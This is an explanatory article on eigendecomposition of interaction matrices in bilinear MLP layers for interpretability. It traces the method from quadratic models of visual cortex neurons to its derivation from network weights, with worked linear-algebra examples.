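# Eigendecomposition of quadratic interaction matrices in bilinear MLP layers

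## Bilinear layers, quadratic forms and eigenvectors

Eigendecomposition of interaction matrices is a method for finding which input patterns drive a given output of a neural network layer, using only the network's weights. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain trained networks by analyzing their internal computations. The method applies to bilinear MLP layers, whose output along any chosen direction is a weighted sum of products of pairs of input entries. The coefficients in that sum form a symmetric matrix, which has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors. The sum can be rewritten as a weighted sum of the squares of the input's components along these eigenvectors. Users of the method treat the eigenvectors as candidates for the patterns that the layer has learned to detect.

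### MLP layers and activation functions

A neural network passes vectors, which are lists of numbers, through a sequence of layers. The numbers that flow through it for a particular input are its activations. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. One very common kind of layer is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. It multiplies its input x by a matrix W, applies a fixed function σ to each entry of the result separately, and multiplies what comes out by a second matrix P:

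P σ(Wx)

Each entry of the middle vector σ(Wx) is a hidden neuron, and σ is the activation function. A standard choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU and Swish are smooth variants. Some layers also add constants, called biases, before applying σ, but W can include these if the input has an extra entry fixed at 1. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, alternate MLP layers with attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. According to *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023), MLP layers contain about two thirds of a transformer's parameters.

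Without σ, such a layer would be easy to interpret. The two matrices would multiply into a single matrix, PW, whose entry in row i and column j would give the effect of input j on output i, whatever the other inputs were. With an activation function, that effect can depend on the other inputs. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to its value when x₂ is 5 but nothing when x₂ is −5. The effect of x₁ therefore has no fixed size that can be read from the weights.

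*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) explains that a layer of ReLU neurons divides the input space into regions, and that within each region the layer acts as a linear map, plus a constant if there are biases. Each region has its own map, which depends on which neurons are on, and n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Sharkey describes the resulting difficulty as circular. One can rewrite σ(Wx) as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and m(x) has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. If we had a simple account of how m(x) depends on x, the rest would be linear algebra. But in general the only way to find m(x) is to run the layer on x, which is the computation we were trying to explain.

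Smooth activation functions are no easier to trace, even though they have no sharp regions. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) point out in *Weight-based Decomposition* that a nonlinear activation typically creates interactions of all orders between its inputs, meaning products of two inputs, three inputs and so on.

### Gated linear units and the bilinear layer

A gated linear unit, or GLU, builds its hidden neurons from two matrices instead of one:

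P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

The second factor works as a gate. If σ is the sigmoid function, for example, each entry of σ(Vx) lies between 0 and 1 and scales the matching entry of Wx. GLUs have largely replaced plain ReLU and GELU layers in language models. The most popular variant is SwiGLU, in which σ is Swish, and *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it.

Dauphin and colleagues, who introduced the GLU in 2016, also suggested leaving the activation function out. They called the result a bilinear layer and credited the idea to a 2007 paper by Mnih and Hinton, as Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, recounts. What remains is

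P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

and hidden neuron a is now the product (w_a·x)(v_a·x), where w_a and v_a are row a of W and row a of V, and the dot stands for the usual sum of entry-by-entry products. The name "bilinear" refers to the fact that this product is linear in either factor when the other stays fixed. As a function of x it is not linear at all: doubling x quadruples it.

Bilinear layers train competitively. In Shazeer's comparison of transformers with matched parameters and computation, the final log-perplexity on held-out text was 1.648 with bilinear layers, 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU (lower is better).

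Bilinear layers are attractive for interpretability because their product can be multiplied out. Neuron a becomes a sum over all pairs of input entries, and the weight on the pair x_j x_k is the j-th entry of w_a times the k-th entry of v_a. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) describes a bilinear layer as a polynomial of degree two. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) adds that a three-index array of weights describes the layer exactly, so one can analyze it without running it on any data. In a neuron that computes x₁x₂, raising x₁ by 1 adds x₂ to the result, so the effect of one input still depends on the other, as it did with ReLU. Unlike with ReLU, this dependence follows one rule everywhere, and the weights give its coefficients.

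### Directions and features

An activation vector with d entries is a point in a d-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a vector of length one. The dot product of the activations with a direction measures how far they extend along it. Interpretability researchers care about directions because networks seem to use them to represent things. Sharkey writes that, to a first approximation, particular roles or representations belong to particular directions in activation space, and that the field calls these features. Pearce and colleagues use the word even more loosely, for any direction that appears interpretable, which leaves a person to judge whether the direction makes sense.

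Some directions have a known role from the start. At the end of a language model, the unembedding matrix turns the final activations into one score for each token, a token being a word or piece of a word. The score of a token is the dot product of the activations with that token's row of the matrix, and this row is the token's unembedding direction. An image classifier for handwritten digits has ten of them, one per digit. (Unembedding directions need not have length one; their length only rescales the score.)

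A network's architecture can also single out a set of axes, so that rotating them would change the function the network computes. Such a set is called a privileged basis, and the neurons of a ReLU layer are an example. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees counterclockwise first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The results differ because ReLU acts on each axis separately. Pearce and colleagues argue that, for this reason, an analyst cannot freely replace the neurons of an ordinary MLP with a more convenient set of directions. It is less obvious whether the same restriction applies to a bilinear layer, which has no activation function but still multiplies entry by entry.

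Where no direction has a known role, the usual way to look for features is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In one of the language models studied in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), the activations had 512 entries, and the SAE's dictionary had four times as many directions, of which it used 30 at a time. Many of the directions SAEs find look meaningful, but an SAE learns from activations on a particular dataset and shows only which features are present. A method that starts from the weights might also show how the weights produce those features.

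### Quadratic forms in two variables

Choose an output direction u, such as the unembedding direction of the digit 5, and ask only how far a bilinear layer's output extends along it. For each input the answer is one number. Since every hidden neuron is a weighted sum of products of two input entries, this number is such a sum as well. Mathematicians call a function of this kind a quadratic form. One can always write it as xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix, meaning that its entry in row j and column k equals its entry in row k and column j. For a bilinear layer, Q is the interaction matrix for the direction u. With two inputs, the formula multiplies out to

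xᵀQx = Q₁₁x₁² + 2Q₁₂x₁x₂ + Q₂₂x₂²

The entries on the diagonal of Q weight the squares, and the entry off the diagonal weights the product of the two inputs.

With only two inputs, we can plot the function as a surface whose height at the point (x₁, x₂) is xᵀQx. *An Introduction to the Conjugate Gradient Method Without the Agonizing Pain* (Shewchuk, 1994) illustrates the possible shapes. The form x₁² + x₂² is a round bowl with its lowest point at the origin, and −x₁² − x₂² is the same bowl upside down. The form x₁² − x₂² is a saddle, which rises along the first axis and falls along the second. The form x₁² is a trough, which rises to either side along the first axis and stays level along the second. Shewchuk's forms also include linear and constant terms, which move the bottom of a bowl without changing its shape. The form xᵀQx has neither, so its height is zero at the origin and the same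 at x and −x.

In these examples the landscape happens to line up with the coordinate axes, and that makes the formulas easy to read. Usually it does not. The form x₁x₂ contains no squares and resembles none of the shapes above, yet it rises along the diagonal where x₁ = x₂ and falls along the other diagonal, where x₁ = −x₂. It is a saddle turned by 45 degrees, as one can check by rewriting it:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

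In the new coordinates, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the expression has only squares and no product. Trial and error is enough to find such coordinates for two inputs, but not for 512, where the landscape is also impossible to draw.

### Eigenvectors and the spectral theorem

Eigenvectors provide the right coordinates in every case. Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes the vector's direction. Shewchuk describes an eigenvector as a nonzero vector that does not rotate when the matrix is applied to it, except perhaps to point in exactly the opposite direction. In symbols, Qq = λq, where the eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretching. Shewchuk's running example is the matrix with rows (3, 2) and (2, 6). It sends (1, 0) to (3, 2), so (1, 0) is not an eigenvector. It sends (1, 2) to (7, 14) and (−2, 1) to (−4, 2), so these two vectors are eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 7 and 2. They are perpendicular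 to each other.

The spectral theorem guarantees that this was no accident. If Q is a symmetric matrix of real numbers with d rows and d columns, then it has d eigenvectors q_1, …, q_d, each of length one and each perpendicular to all the others. Their eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_d are real numbers, and

Q = Σ λ_i q_i q_iᵀ

Symmetry is essential here, because a matrix without it may have no real eigenvectors. For example, the matrix that rotates the plane by 90 degrees has none, because it changes the direction of every nonzero vector. Symmetry also makes the eigenvectors perpendicular. When the eigenvalues λ_1 and λ_2 differ, this follows from (Qq_1)·q_2 = q_1·(Qq_2), which holds for any symmetric Q. The equation becomes λ_1(q_1·q_2) = λ_2(q_1·q_2), so q_1·q_2 must be zero.

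Putting x on both sides of the formula for Q gives the equation on which the whole method rests:

xᵀQx = Σ λ_i (q_i·x)²

The output is a weighted sum of squares, one for each eigenvector, with no cross terms. For Shewchuk's matrix, the form 3x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 6x₂² becomes 7((x₁ + 2x₂)/√5)² + 2((−2x₁ + x₂)/√5)². Each term λ_i(q_i·x)² is the activation of eigenvector q_i, which is its contribution to the output for input x.

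The eigenvalues determine the shape of the surface, and the eigenvectors determine its orientation. The surface curves upward along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue and downward along one with a negative eigenvalue, and the larger the eigenvalue's magnitude, the steeper the curve. In two dimensions, two positive eigenvalues make a bowl, one of each sign makes a saddle, and a positive one and a zero make a trough. Shewchuk's matrix, with eigenvalues 7 and 2, gives a bowl that is steeper along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is 7. In more dimensions, a layer's surface can rise along some eigenvectors, fall along others and stay level along the rest. The full list of eigenvalues, usually ordered by magnitude, is called the spectrum.

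The largest eigenvalue is the maximum output over inputs of length one. For such an input x, the squares (q_i·x)² add up to 1, so the output is an average of the eigenvalues weighted by these squares. This average can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, and it equals that value when x points along the matching eigenvector. More generally, an input along that eigenvector maximizes the output among all inputs of the same length.

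For a layer with 512 inputs, each output direction has 512 eigenvectors, whose activations add up exactly to what the layer computes along that direction. Calculating them requires no data. The spectral theorem holds for every symmetric matrix, even a random one, so having eigenvectors is not evidence that a layer has learned anything. The eigenvectors are also perpendicular because of the algebra, whereas Sharkey notes that networks probably represent more features than they have neurons, along directions that overlap.

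## Quadratic models of visual neurons, 2002 to 2006

Neuroscientists used eigenvectors to interpret quadratic functions about two decades before anyone applied the idea to bilinear MLP layers. They wanted to know which images make a neuron in the visual cortex respond, and for one common type of neuron they could not find this out with a linear model.

### Complex cells and squared filters

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex devoted to vision. Its neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes, and many respond best to a bar or edge at a particular angle. In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel sorted these neurons into two groups. Simple cells respond to a bar at a specific position, whereas complex cells respond to a bar at the right angle even if its exact position varies.

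To model such cells, we can treat an image as a vector x of pixel brightnesses, measured from the average gray, so that −x is the photographic negative of x. A filter is a vector k with one weight per pixel, and its response to the image is k·x. Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, describe the classical model of a simple cell as a single filter. Its weights form a Gabor pattern, which consists of parallel light and dark stripes that fade toward the edges.

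A single linear filter can't describe a complex cell. As Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005) explain in *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, complex cells respond equally to a stimulus and to an otherwise identical stimulus of opposite contrast. A linear filter gives opposite responses to x and −x, but its square gives the same response to both. The classical model of a complex cell, called the energy model, adds two squares:

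(k_1·x)² + (k_2·x)²

Both filters are Gabor patterns with the same position, angle and stripe width, but the stripes of one are shifted by a quarter of a cycle. When a striped image slides across them, one response follows a sine and the other a cosine. Since sin² + cos² = 1, the sum of their squares hardly changes, which makes the model insensitive to the stripes' exact position. This sum is a quadratic form with the matrix k_1k_1ᵀ + k_2k_2ᵀ. If the two filters are perpendicular and equally long, they are eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues, and all the other eigenvalues are zero.

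### Estimating filters from recordings

Spike-triggered covariance estimates a neuron's filters from the stimuli shown and the spikes recorded. Touryan, Lau and Dan used it on complex cells in cats in 2002, and *Spike-triggered neural characterization* (Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, 2006) describes the procedure. The experimenter shows the animal a long series of random images and collects those that came just before a spike. Averaging these images would recover the filter of a simple cell, but for a complex cell the average is close to zero because every image and its negative are equally likely to cause a spike. The experimenter therefore computes the covariance matrix of the collected images, which gives their variance in every direction, and looks for eigenvectors along which this variance differs from that of all the images shown.

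A short calculation shows why these eigenvectors are the right ones. Suppose that the firing rate is proportional to xᵀQx, and that the images come from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction. The covariance matrix of the images that cause spikes is then

I + 2Q / (λ_1 + … + λ_d)

where I is the identity matrix. It has the same eigenvectors as Q. For the energy model with perpendicular, equally long filters, the variance is 2 along both filters and 1 in every other direction. When Schwartz and colleagues simulated such a cell with 48-pixel stimuli and 4,298 spikes, two eigenvalues stood well above the rest. Their eigenvectors spanned the same plane as the two filters, while the eigenvectors they examined from the remaining 46 dimensions looked arbitrary.

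Real complex cells fit this picture in part. In *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) found two significant eigenvectors in 17 of the 26 cat cells they analyzed this way, and only one in the others. The paired eigenvectors resembled Gabor patterns about a quarter of a cycle apart. Rust and colleagues often found more than two filters in macaque cells. One typical complex cell had seven filters that raised its firing and seven that lowered it. When they played one of the additional filters back to a cell as a movie, the cell responded strongly, although the energy model predicted only a weak response. The filters that lowered firing seemed mostly to divide the response, which no weighted sum of squares can do.

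The estimates also depend on the stimuli. Schwartz and colleagues warn that the method is guaranteed to work only for Gaussian stimuli. In one of their simulations, replacing Gaussian pixels with black-and-white ones produced two significant filters that the model neuron did not have. This problem does not arise for a trained network, because its quadratic function is already known.

### Eigenvectors of learned quadratic units

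Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, worked with functions of this known kind. They had trained a set of artificial units with slow feature analysis, an algorithm that searches for functions whose output changes as slowly as possible over time. The training data were image sequences, made by moving, rotating and zooming a small window over photographs of natural scenes. Each image had 16 × 16 pixels, which they compressed to 50 numbers. Each unit computed a polynomial of degree two:

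g(x) = xᵀQx + fᵀx + c

This quadratic form is inhomogeneous because it has a linear term, given by the vector f, and a constant c in addition to the quadratic term. Berkes and Wiskott put a factor of ½ in front of their matrix, so their eigenvalues are twice those of Q. A bilinear layer without biases has only the quadratic term, and biases add the linear and constant terms.

One way to inspect such a unit is to display the eigenvectors of Q as images. Ordered from the largest eigenvalue down, the first image shows the input of length one that maximizes the quadratic term, the second shows the best input perpendicular to the first, and so on. For some units the images were easy to interpret. In unit 4, the top two eigenvectors were Gabor patterns a quarter of a cycle apart with almost equal eigenvalues, as in the energy model. The two with the most negative eigenvalues were Gabor patterns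 at right angles to these, so stripes in that orientation inhibited the unit. In unit 28, the top two and bottom two eigenvectors had the same orientation but occupied opposite halves of the image. An edge in one half excited the unit, an edge in the other half inhibited it, and an edge through both produced only a weak response.

Berkes and Wiskott considered this analysis incomplete. The remaining eigenvectors of both units were hard to interpret, although some had large eigenvalues. The eigenvectors of Q also do not depend on f, which can change which inputs the unit responds to most strongly.

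### The best input of a given length

To include the linear term, Berkes and Wiskott compute the optimal excitatory stimulus x⁺, the input that maximizes g among all inputs of a fixed length r. Without the length limit there may be no maximum. At x⁺ the gradient of g, which is 2Qx + f, must point straight toward or away from the origin. Otherwise a small step that kept the length fixed could still raise the output. So 2Qx + f = 2μx for some number μ, and solving for x gives

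x = Σ (q_i·f) / (2(μ − λ_i)) q_i

At the maximum, μ is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue, λ_1. As μ rises above λ_1, every coefficient in the sum shrinks toward zero, and x gets shorter. Only one value of μ therefore gives x length r, and bisection can find it. Running the same search on −g gives the optimal inhibitory stimulus, which minimizes the output.

A unit with two inputs shows how far the answer can lie from the top eigenvector. Take

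g(x) = 2x₁² + x₂² + 8x₁ + 12x₂

The eigenvectors of Q are the two coordinate axes, with eigenvalues 2 and 1, and f is (8, 12). The formula for x becomes (4/(μ − 2), 6/(μ − 1)). For inputs of length 5, μ = 3, which gives x⁺ = (4, 3) and an output of 109. The top eigenvector scaled to the same length, (5, 0), gives 90. The best input is 37 degrees away from the top eigenvector. The linear term also breaks the symmetry between an input and its negative, so the output at (−4, −3) is −27, not 109.

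The angle between the best input and the top eigenvector depends on the chosen length r. The best input of length 2.8 is (2, 2), at 45 degrees, and the best input of length 8.9 is (8, 4), at 27 degrees. The best very short inputs point nearly along f, and the best very long ones point nearly along the top eigenvector. Berkes and Wiskott usually set r to the average length of the inputs, so that x⁺ is comparable to what the unit normally receives.

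The search works only if f has some component along the top eigenvector. If f were (0, 12), the formula would give (0, 6/(μ − 1)), which is always shorter than 6 when μ is above 2. For length 10 there would be two equally good inputs, (8, 6) and (−8, 6), and the search would find neither.

The linear term mattered little in Berkes and Wiskott's own units. Over 90,000 test inputs, the quadratic term was larger on average than the linear term in 46 of the 50 units, so the optimal stimuli looked much like the top eigenvectors. They caution that this need not hold elsewhere, and cite recordings from the gerbil's ear in which both terms were present. When f is zero, no search is needed, because x⁺ is the top eigenvector scaled to length r, with either sign.

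### Invariances

The best input, x⁺, reveals little about what else the unit responds to. Berkes and Wiskott therefore look for the directions in which changing x⁺ lowers the output least. They call these directions "invariances", although the output stays constant along them only in special cases.

They chose this loose definition because the strict one is uninformative. At a typical input, the output rises fastest in one direction and, to a first approximation, stays the same in every direction perpendicular to it. For inputs of fixed length in 50 dimensions, a unit is therefore invariant in a 48-dimensional set of directions, most of which have no easy interpretation. At x⁺, the output falls in every direction but at different rates, so the directions can be ranked.

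The ranking uses paths that keep the length fixed. Starting at x⁺ and moving toward a perpendicular direction w of length one, the input after a turn through the angle α is

x(α) = cos(α) x⁺ + sin(α) r w

The second derivative at α = 0 measures how sharply the output begins to fall. It equals 2r²wᵀQw minus a number that is the same for every w, so the flattest direction is the one with the largest wᵀQw. Finding this direction is another eigenvector problem, for Q restricted to directions perpendicular to x⁺.

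If f and c are zero, these directions are the remaining eigenvectors of Q, and the output along the path from q_1 toward q_i is

r²(λ_1 cos²α + λ_i sin²α)

When an eigenvalue is close to λ_1, the output therefore stays nearly constant along the corresponding path. In unit 4, the second eigenvalue was 99.7 percent of the first. Following its path shifted the stripes of the Gabor pattern, and after 90 degrees the unit still gave 99.6 percent of its maximum output. Following another path rotated the pattern, and the output fell below 80 percent of the maximum at 55 degrees. Other units were invariant to changes in the size, position, frequency or curvature of the best pattern.

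Each of these units has 49 invariances, and even a random quadratic form has a ranked list of them. To find out which of the units' invariances reflect learning, Berkes and Wiskott generated 50,000 random quadratic forms whose outputs had the same mean and variance on the input data as those of the real units. They took the second derivative of each random form along one randomly chosen invariance. They counted an invariance of a real unit as significant if the output changed so little along it that the second derivative fell outside the 95 percent confidence interval from the random forms. They found that 28 percent of the invariances were significant, and 46 of the 50 units had at least three significant ones. The stripe-shifting invariance was always significant. Because the test treats each invariance separately and the eigenvalues of one matrix are not independent, it can't establish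 that several invariances of a unit are jointly significant.

### Cautions that apply to any quadratic unit

The problems caused by the linear term disappear when f is zero. Berkes and Wiskott's other cautions apply to every quadratic unit, including an output direction of a bilinear layer.

Berkes and Wiskott disagree with earlier work about how to interpret the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues lie between the two extremes. In 2003, Hashimoto and, separately, Bartsch and Obermayer learned quadratic forms without a linear term from natural images. They displayed the eigenvectors as "relevant features" and discarded some that looked unstructured. Berkes and Wiskott accept this reading only for the eigenvectors with the largest positive and the largest negative eigenvalue. They think the rest should be applied to the optimal stimuli as transformations, since an eigenvector that looks like noise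 can still produce a recognizable change, such as a bend in the stripes. In one of Hashimoto's units, the third eigenvector was a Gabor pattern at a slightly different angle from the top two. Hashimoto thought this made the unit hard to interpret, but Berkes and Wiskott suggest that the eigenvector might simply encode tolerance to rotation.

The best input may also be unlike anything the unit normally receives. If inputs near x⁺ are rare, other inputs account for most of the unit's activity and may describe the unit better. An output at x⁺ far outside the normal range suggests this problem. The eigenvectors of Q cannot show whether such inputs are rare, because they contain no information about how often each input occurs.

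Nor do the eigenvectors give the only way to write a quadratic form as a sum of squares. For example,

4x₁² + x₂² = ½(2x₁ + x₂)² + ½(2x₁ − x₂)²

The left side uses the eigenvectors, and the right side uses two filters that are not perpendicular, but both give the same output for every input. In general, one can scale each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value, then mix the filters with positive eigenvalues by any rotation, and separately do the same for those with negative eigenvalues. When Berkes and Wiskott randomly mixed the filters of unit 4 in this way, the new filters looked less structured than the eigenvectors, although their orientation and stripe width remained recognizable. Rust and colleagues similarly warn that in spike-triggered covariance, the recordings determine the subspace that the filters span, but the individual filters should not be taken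 as literal mechanisms.

Later work raised the possibility that a single feature needs many eigenvectors. In *Maximally Informative "Stimulus Energies" in the Analysis of Neural Responses*, Rajan and Bialek (2013) simulated an auditory neuron that responds to the power of a sound in one frequency band, averaged over time. They found two main eigenvectors when the averaging was brief, as in the energy model, and many when it was longer. These many eigenvectors were copies of one filter, shifted in time and adjusted to be perpendicular. They therefore proposed treating the whole quadratic form as the feature.

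## From weights to eigenvectors, 2023 to 2024

Berkes and Wiskott's training algorithm directly produced the coefficients of each quadratic unit's matrix. Training a bilinear layer instead produces three matrices, W, V and P, and an analyst first has to work out the coefficients from them. Sharkey showed how to do this for the whole layer in 2023. In June 2024, Pearce and colleagues reduced the result to one symmetric matrix per output direction and computed its eigenvectors.

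### The bilinear tensor

In symbols, the sum over pairs of input entries that hidden neuron a computes is

(w_a·x)(v_a·x) = Σ_j Σ_k W_aj V_ak x_j x_k

Each coefficient W_aj V_ak has three indices, one for the neuron and two for the pair of inputs. Sharkey collects these coefficients in a three-index array, or third-order tensor. The layer's outputs are weighted sums of its hidden neurons, with weights from P, so their coefficients form a tensor too. This is the bilinear tensor B:

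B_ojk = Σ_a P_oa W_aj V_ak

Here o indexes the outputs, and B_ojk is the weight of the product x_j x_k in output o. The layer multiplies B by x along the index j and again along the index k, in either order. Each multiplication is linear, so the layer is nonlinear only because x enters twice.

B does not have to be stored in full, because W, V and P together contain all the information in B. In a language model whose activations have 512 entries and whose bilinear layers have 2,048 hidden neurons, B has 512³ entries, or about 134 million, while the three matrices together have about 3 million. *Bilinear*, a documentation page for a software library that analyzes these layers, describes the full tensor as often intractable for neural networks. The library stores the three matrices instead.

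The same expansion works for features. Suppose that an input contains two of them, so that x = sy + tz, where y and z are the feature directions and s and t are their strengths. Neuron a then computes

s²(w_a·y)(v_a·y) + st[(w_a·y)(v_a·z) + (w_a·z)(v_a·y)] + t²(w_a·z)(v_a·z)

When an input contains two features, each interacts only with itself and with the other. An input with 30 features has 30 self-interactions and 435 interactions between different features, and the output is their sum. Sharkey calls such a layer additively pairwise nonlinear. An analyst can study one pair at a time and add up the results, which isn't possible in an ordinary MLP layer because it has higher-order interactions.

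Sharkey also extended the expansion to a one-layer transformer. The input to its MLP layer is the sum of the current token's vector and the vectors that attention heads bring in from other positions. Multiplying out this sum gives separate terms for the current token paired with itself, the current token paired with a vector from another position, and pairs of vectors from other positions. Elhage and colleagues' earlier mathematical framework for transformers had left out MLP layers because no such expansion was available for them.

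### Sharkey's proposals for reading the tensor

The coefficients alone do not explain a layer, because there are so many of them. Sharkey made some speculative suggestions for what to do next. The simplest was to find the largest entries of B and see which commonly occurring features they connect. Another was higher-order singular value decomposition, which looks for the output directions and input patterns that account for most of a tensor's size.

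The most elaborate suggestion was to treat one factor of the product as a modifier of the other. In P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)), the entries of Wx rescale the entries of Vx, much as the zeros and ones of m(x) do in a ReLU layer, except that Wx is a linear function of x. Sharkey proposed choosing a set of "default output features" for V, then finding which of them each input feature modifies most.

This approach requires choices that the layer does not determine. Exchanging W and V leaves every hidden neuron unchanged, but it swaps which features are the modifiers and which are modified. Sharkey admits that the choice of default features is also somewhat arbitrary. The preferred candidates were statistically independent directions in the activations, and finding these requires running the model on data. None of the suggestions involves the eigenvectors of an interaction matrix.

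Pearce and colleagues found that looking up large entries works for answering specific questions. They trained a one-layer transformer with a bilinear MLP on TinyStories, a dataset of simple machine-written stories, and asked which pairs of tokens make it predict a quotation mark. Each pair consisted of the current token and an earlier one passed on by a particular attention head. Of the 100 largest weights for that head, 99 paired a verb of speaking, such as "say", "shout" or "whisper", with a comma or a colon, which is how a story introduces direct speech.

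However, a list of token pairs does not show what the layer does overall, which is partly why Pearce and colleagues introduced eigenvectors. For images, such a list is of little use, because a 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels and 307,720 different pairs, counting each pixel's pair with itself, and few people could recognize a pen stroke from a table of them. *Bilinear Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), a short web page about the method, also says that the interaction matrix is hard to visualize, but that its eigenvectors are vectors in the input space, so one can display them as images.

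### From three weight matrices to one symmetric matrix

The derivation starts with a single hidden neuron. Since w_a·x equals xᵀw_a and v_a·x equals v_aᵀx,

(w_a·x)(v_a·x) = xᵀ(w_a v_aᵀ)x

The matrix w_a v_aᵀ has one row and one column for every input, and its entry in row j and column k is W_aj V_ak, the coefficient that Sharkey's expansion gives to the pair. (Pearce and colleagues call this matrix an interaction matrix as well. They also write v_i for eigenvectors, which are unrelated to the rows v_a of V.)

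Next, choose an output direction u. The layer's output along u is u·P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)), which is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons. Neuron a has the weight c_a = (Pᵀu)_a, so the output is xᵀMx with

M = Σ c_a w_a v_aᵀ

This matrix is generally not symmetric, and taking its eigenvectors directly would give misleading results. For example, a neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes x₁x₂, and its matrix M has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The only eigenvalue of M is zero, and all its eigenvectors lie along the first axis. This would suggest that the neuron always outputs 0, but it outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

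The remedy is symmetrization. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

M = ½(M + Mᵀ) + ½(M − Mᵀ)

Call the antisymmetric part A. Transposing it reverses its sign, so Aᵀ = −A. For any input x, the number xᵀAx equals its own transpose, as every single number does, and its transpose is xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx. A number that equals its own negative is zero, so A contributes nothing to the output for any x. We can therefore drop it and keep

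Q = ½(M + Mᵀ)

The entries M_jk and M_kj both multiply the product x_j x_k, so only their sum affects the output. Symmetrization divides this sum equally between them without changing the output. For the neuron that computes x₁x₂, it replaces the entries 1 and 0 with ½ and ½.

### Why no other symmetric matrix will do

Could a different symmetric matrix produce the same output and have different eigenvectors? The polarization identity rules this out. Write f(x) for xᵀQx. For any two inputs x and y,

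f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y) = xᵀQy + yᵀQx = 2xᵀQy

where the last step uses the symmetry of Q. Now let x be the input with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and let y be the same for position k. Then xᵀQy is the entry Q_jk, and the identity expresses it through three values of f. If two symmetric matrices give the same output for every input, all their entries must therefore agree.

Q therefore depends only on the function that the layer computes along u, while M also depends on how the weights express this function. Exchanging W and V replaces M with Mᵀ but leaves Q unchanged. Doubling w_a and halving v_a changes neither. In principle, one could reconstruct Q without access to the weights by measuring the output for each input entry alone and for each pair of entries. With 512 inputs this would take 131,328 measurements, whereas computing M from the weights takes none.

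Once Q is known, the spectral theorem turns the output along u into a weighted sum of squares:

xᵀQx = Σ λ_i (q_i·x)²

Hashimoto, Bartsch and Obermayer, and Berkes and Wiskott had already applied this last step to their quadratic units. Pearce and colleagues contributed a way to apply it to any output direction of a neural network layer, starting from the weights.

Pearce and colleagues emphasize that this sum is fully equivalent to the original computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder leaves an unexplained remainder. The equivalence holds for one output direction at a time. Describing a whole layer with 512 outputs takes 512 output directions that span the output space, each with its own 512 eigenvectors, which need not be perpendicular to those for other directions. Together, the 262,144 eigenvectors contain as many numbers as the tensor B. The method therefore simplifies a layer only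 if few output directions matter or most of the eigenvalues are small enough to ignore.

### The eigenvectors of a single neuron

For a layer with one hidden neuron, we can find the eigenvectors by hand. Let the neuron compute (w·x)(v·x), so that

Q = ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ)

Write |w| for the length of w and ŵ for the vector of length one that points the same way, and likewise for v. Suppose first that w and v are not parallel. The eigenvectors then lie along the sum and the difference of ŵ and v̂:

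- along ŵ + v̂, with eigenvalue ½(w·v + |w||v|)
- along ŵ − v̂, with eigenvalue ½(w·v − |w||v|)

To check the sum, multiply it by Q. The result is

½w(v·ŵ + v·v̂) + ½v(w·ŵ + w·v̂)

Let t = ŵ·v̂, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The first bracket is |v|(1 + t) and the second is |w|(1 + t). Since w = |w|ŵ and v = |v|v̂, the expression equals ½|w||v|(1 + t)(ŵ + v̂), so ŵ + v̂ is an eigenvector. Its eigenvalue, ½|w||v|(1 + t), matches the one above because |w||v|t = w·v. The same calculation for ŵ − v̂ gives the eigenvalue ½|w||v|(t − 1). Every vector perpendicular to both w and v has eigenvalue zero, because both terms of Q send it to zero.

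Alfakih (2016), in *On Yielding and Jointly Yielding Entries of Euclidean Distance Matrices*, proves the same result without the factor ½, for use in a problem about distances between points. The proof also shows that one of the two eigenvalues is positive and the other negative whenever w and v are not parallel. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which in that case places w·v strictly between −|w||v| and |w||v|.

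As an example, take w = (1, 0) and v = (3, 4), so that the neuron computes x₁(3x₁ + 4x₂). Here w·v = 3 and |w||v| = 5, and the eigenvalues are 4 and −1. The eigenvectors point along (2, 1) and (1, −2), and

3x₁² + 4x₁x₂ = 4((2x₁ + x₂)/√5)² − ((x₁ − 2x₂)/√5)²

One eigenvector points midway between ŵ and v̂, and the other is perpendicular to it, so neither w nor v is an eigenvector unless the two are parallel. If w and v have length one, the eigenvalues depend only on the angle between them. At 90 degrees the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and at 60 degrees they are ¾ and −¼. When w and v coincide, the neuron computes (w·x)² and its only nonzero eigenvalue is positive, while opposite vectors give −(w·x)² and a negative eigenvalue.

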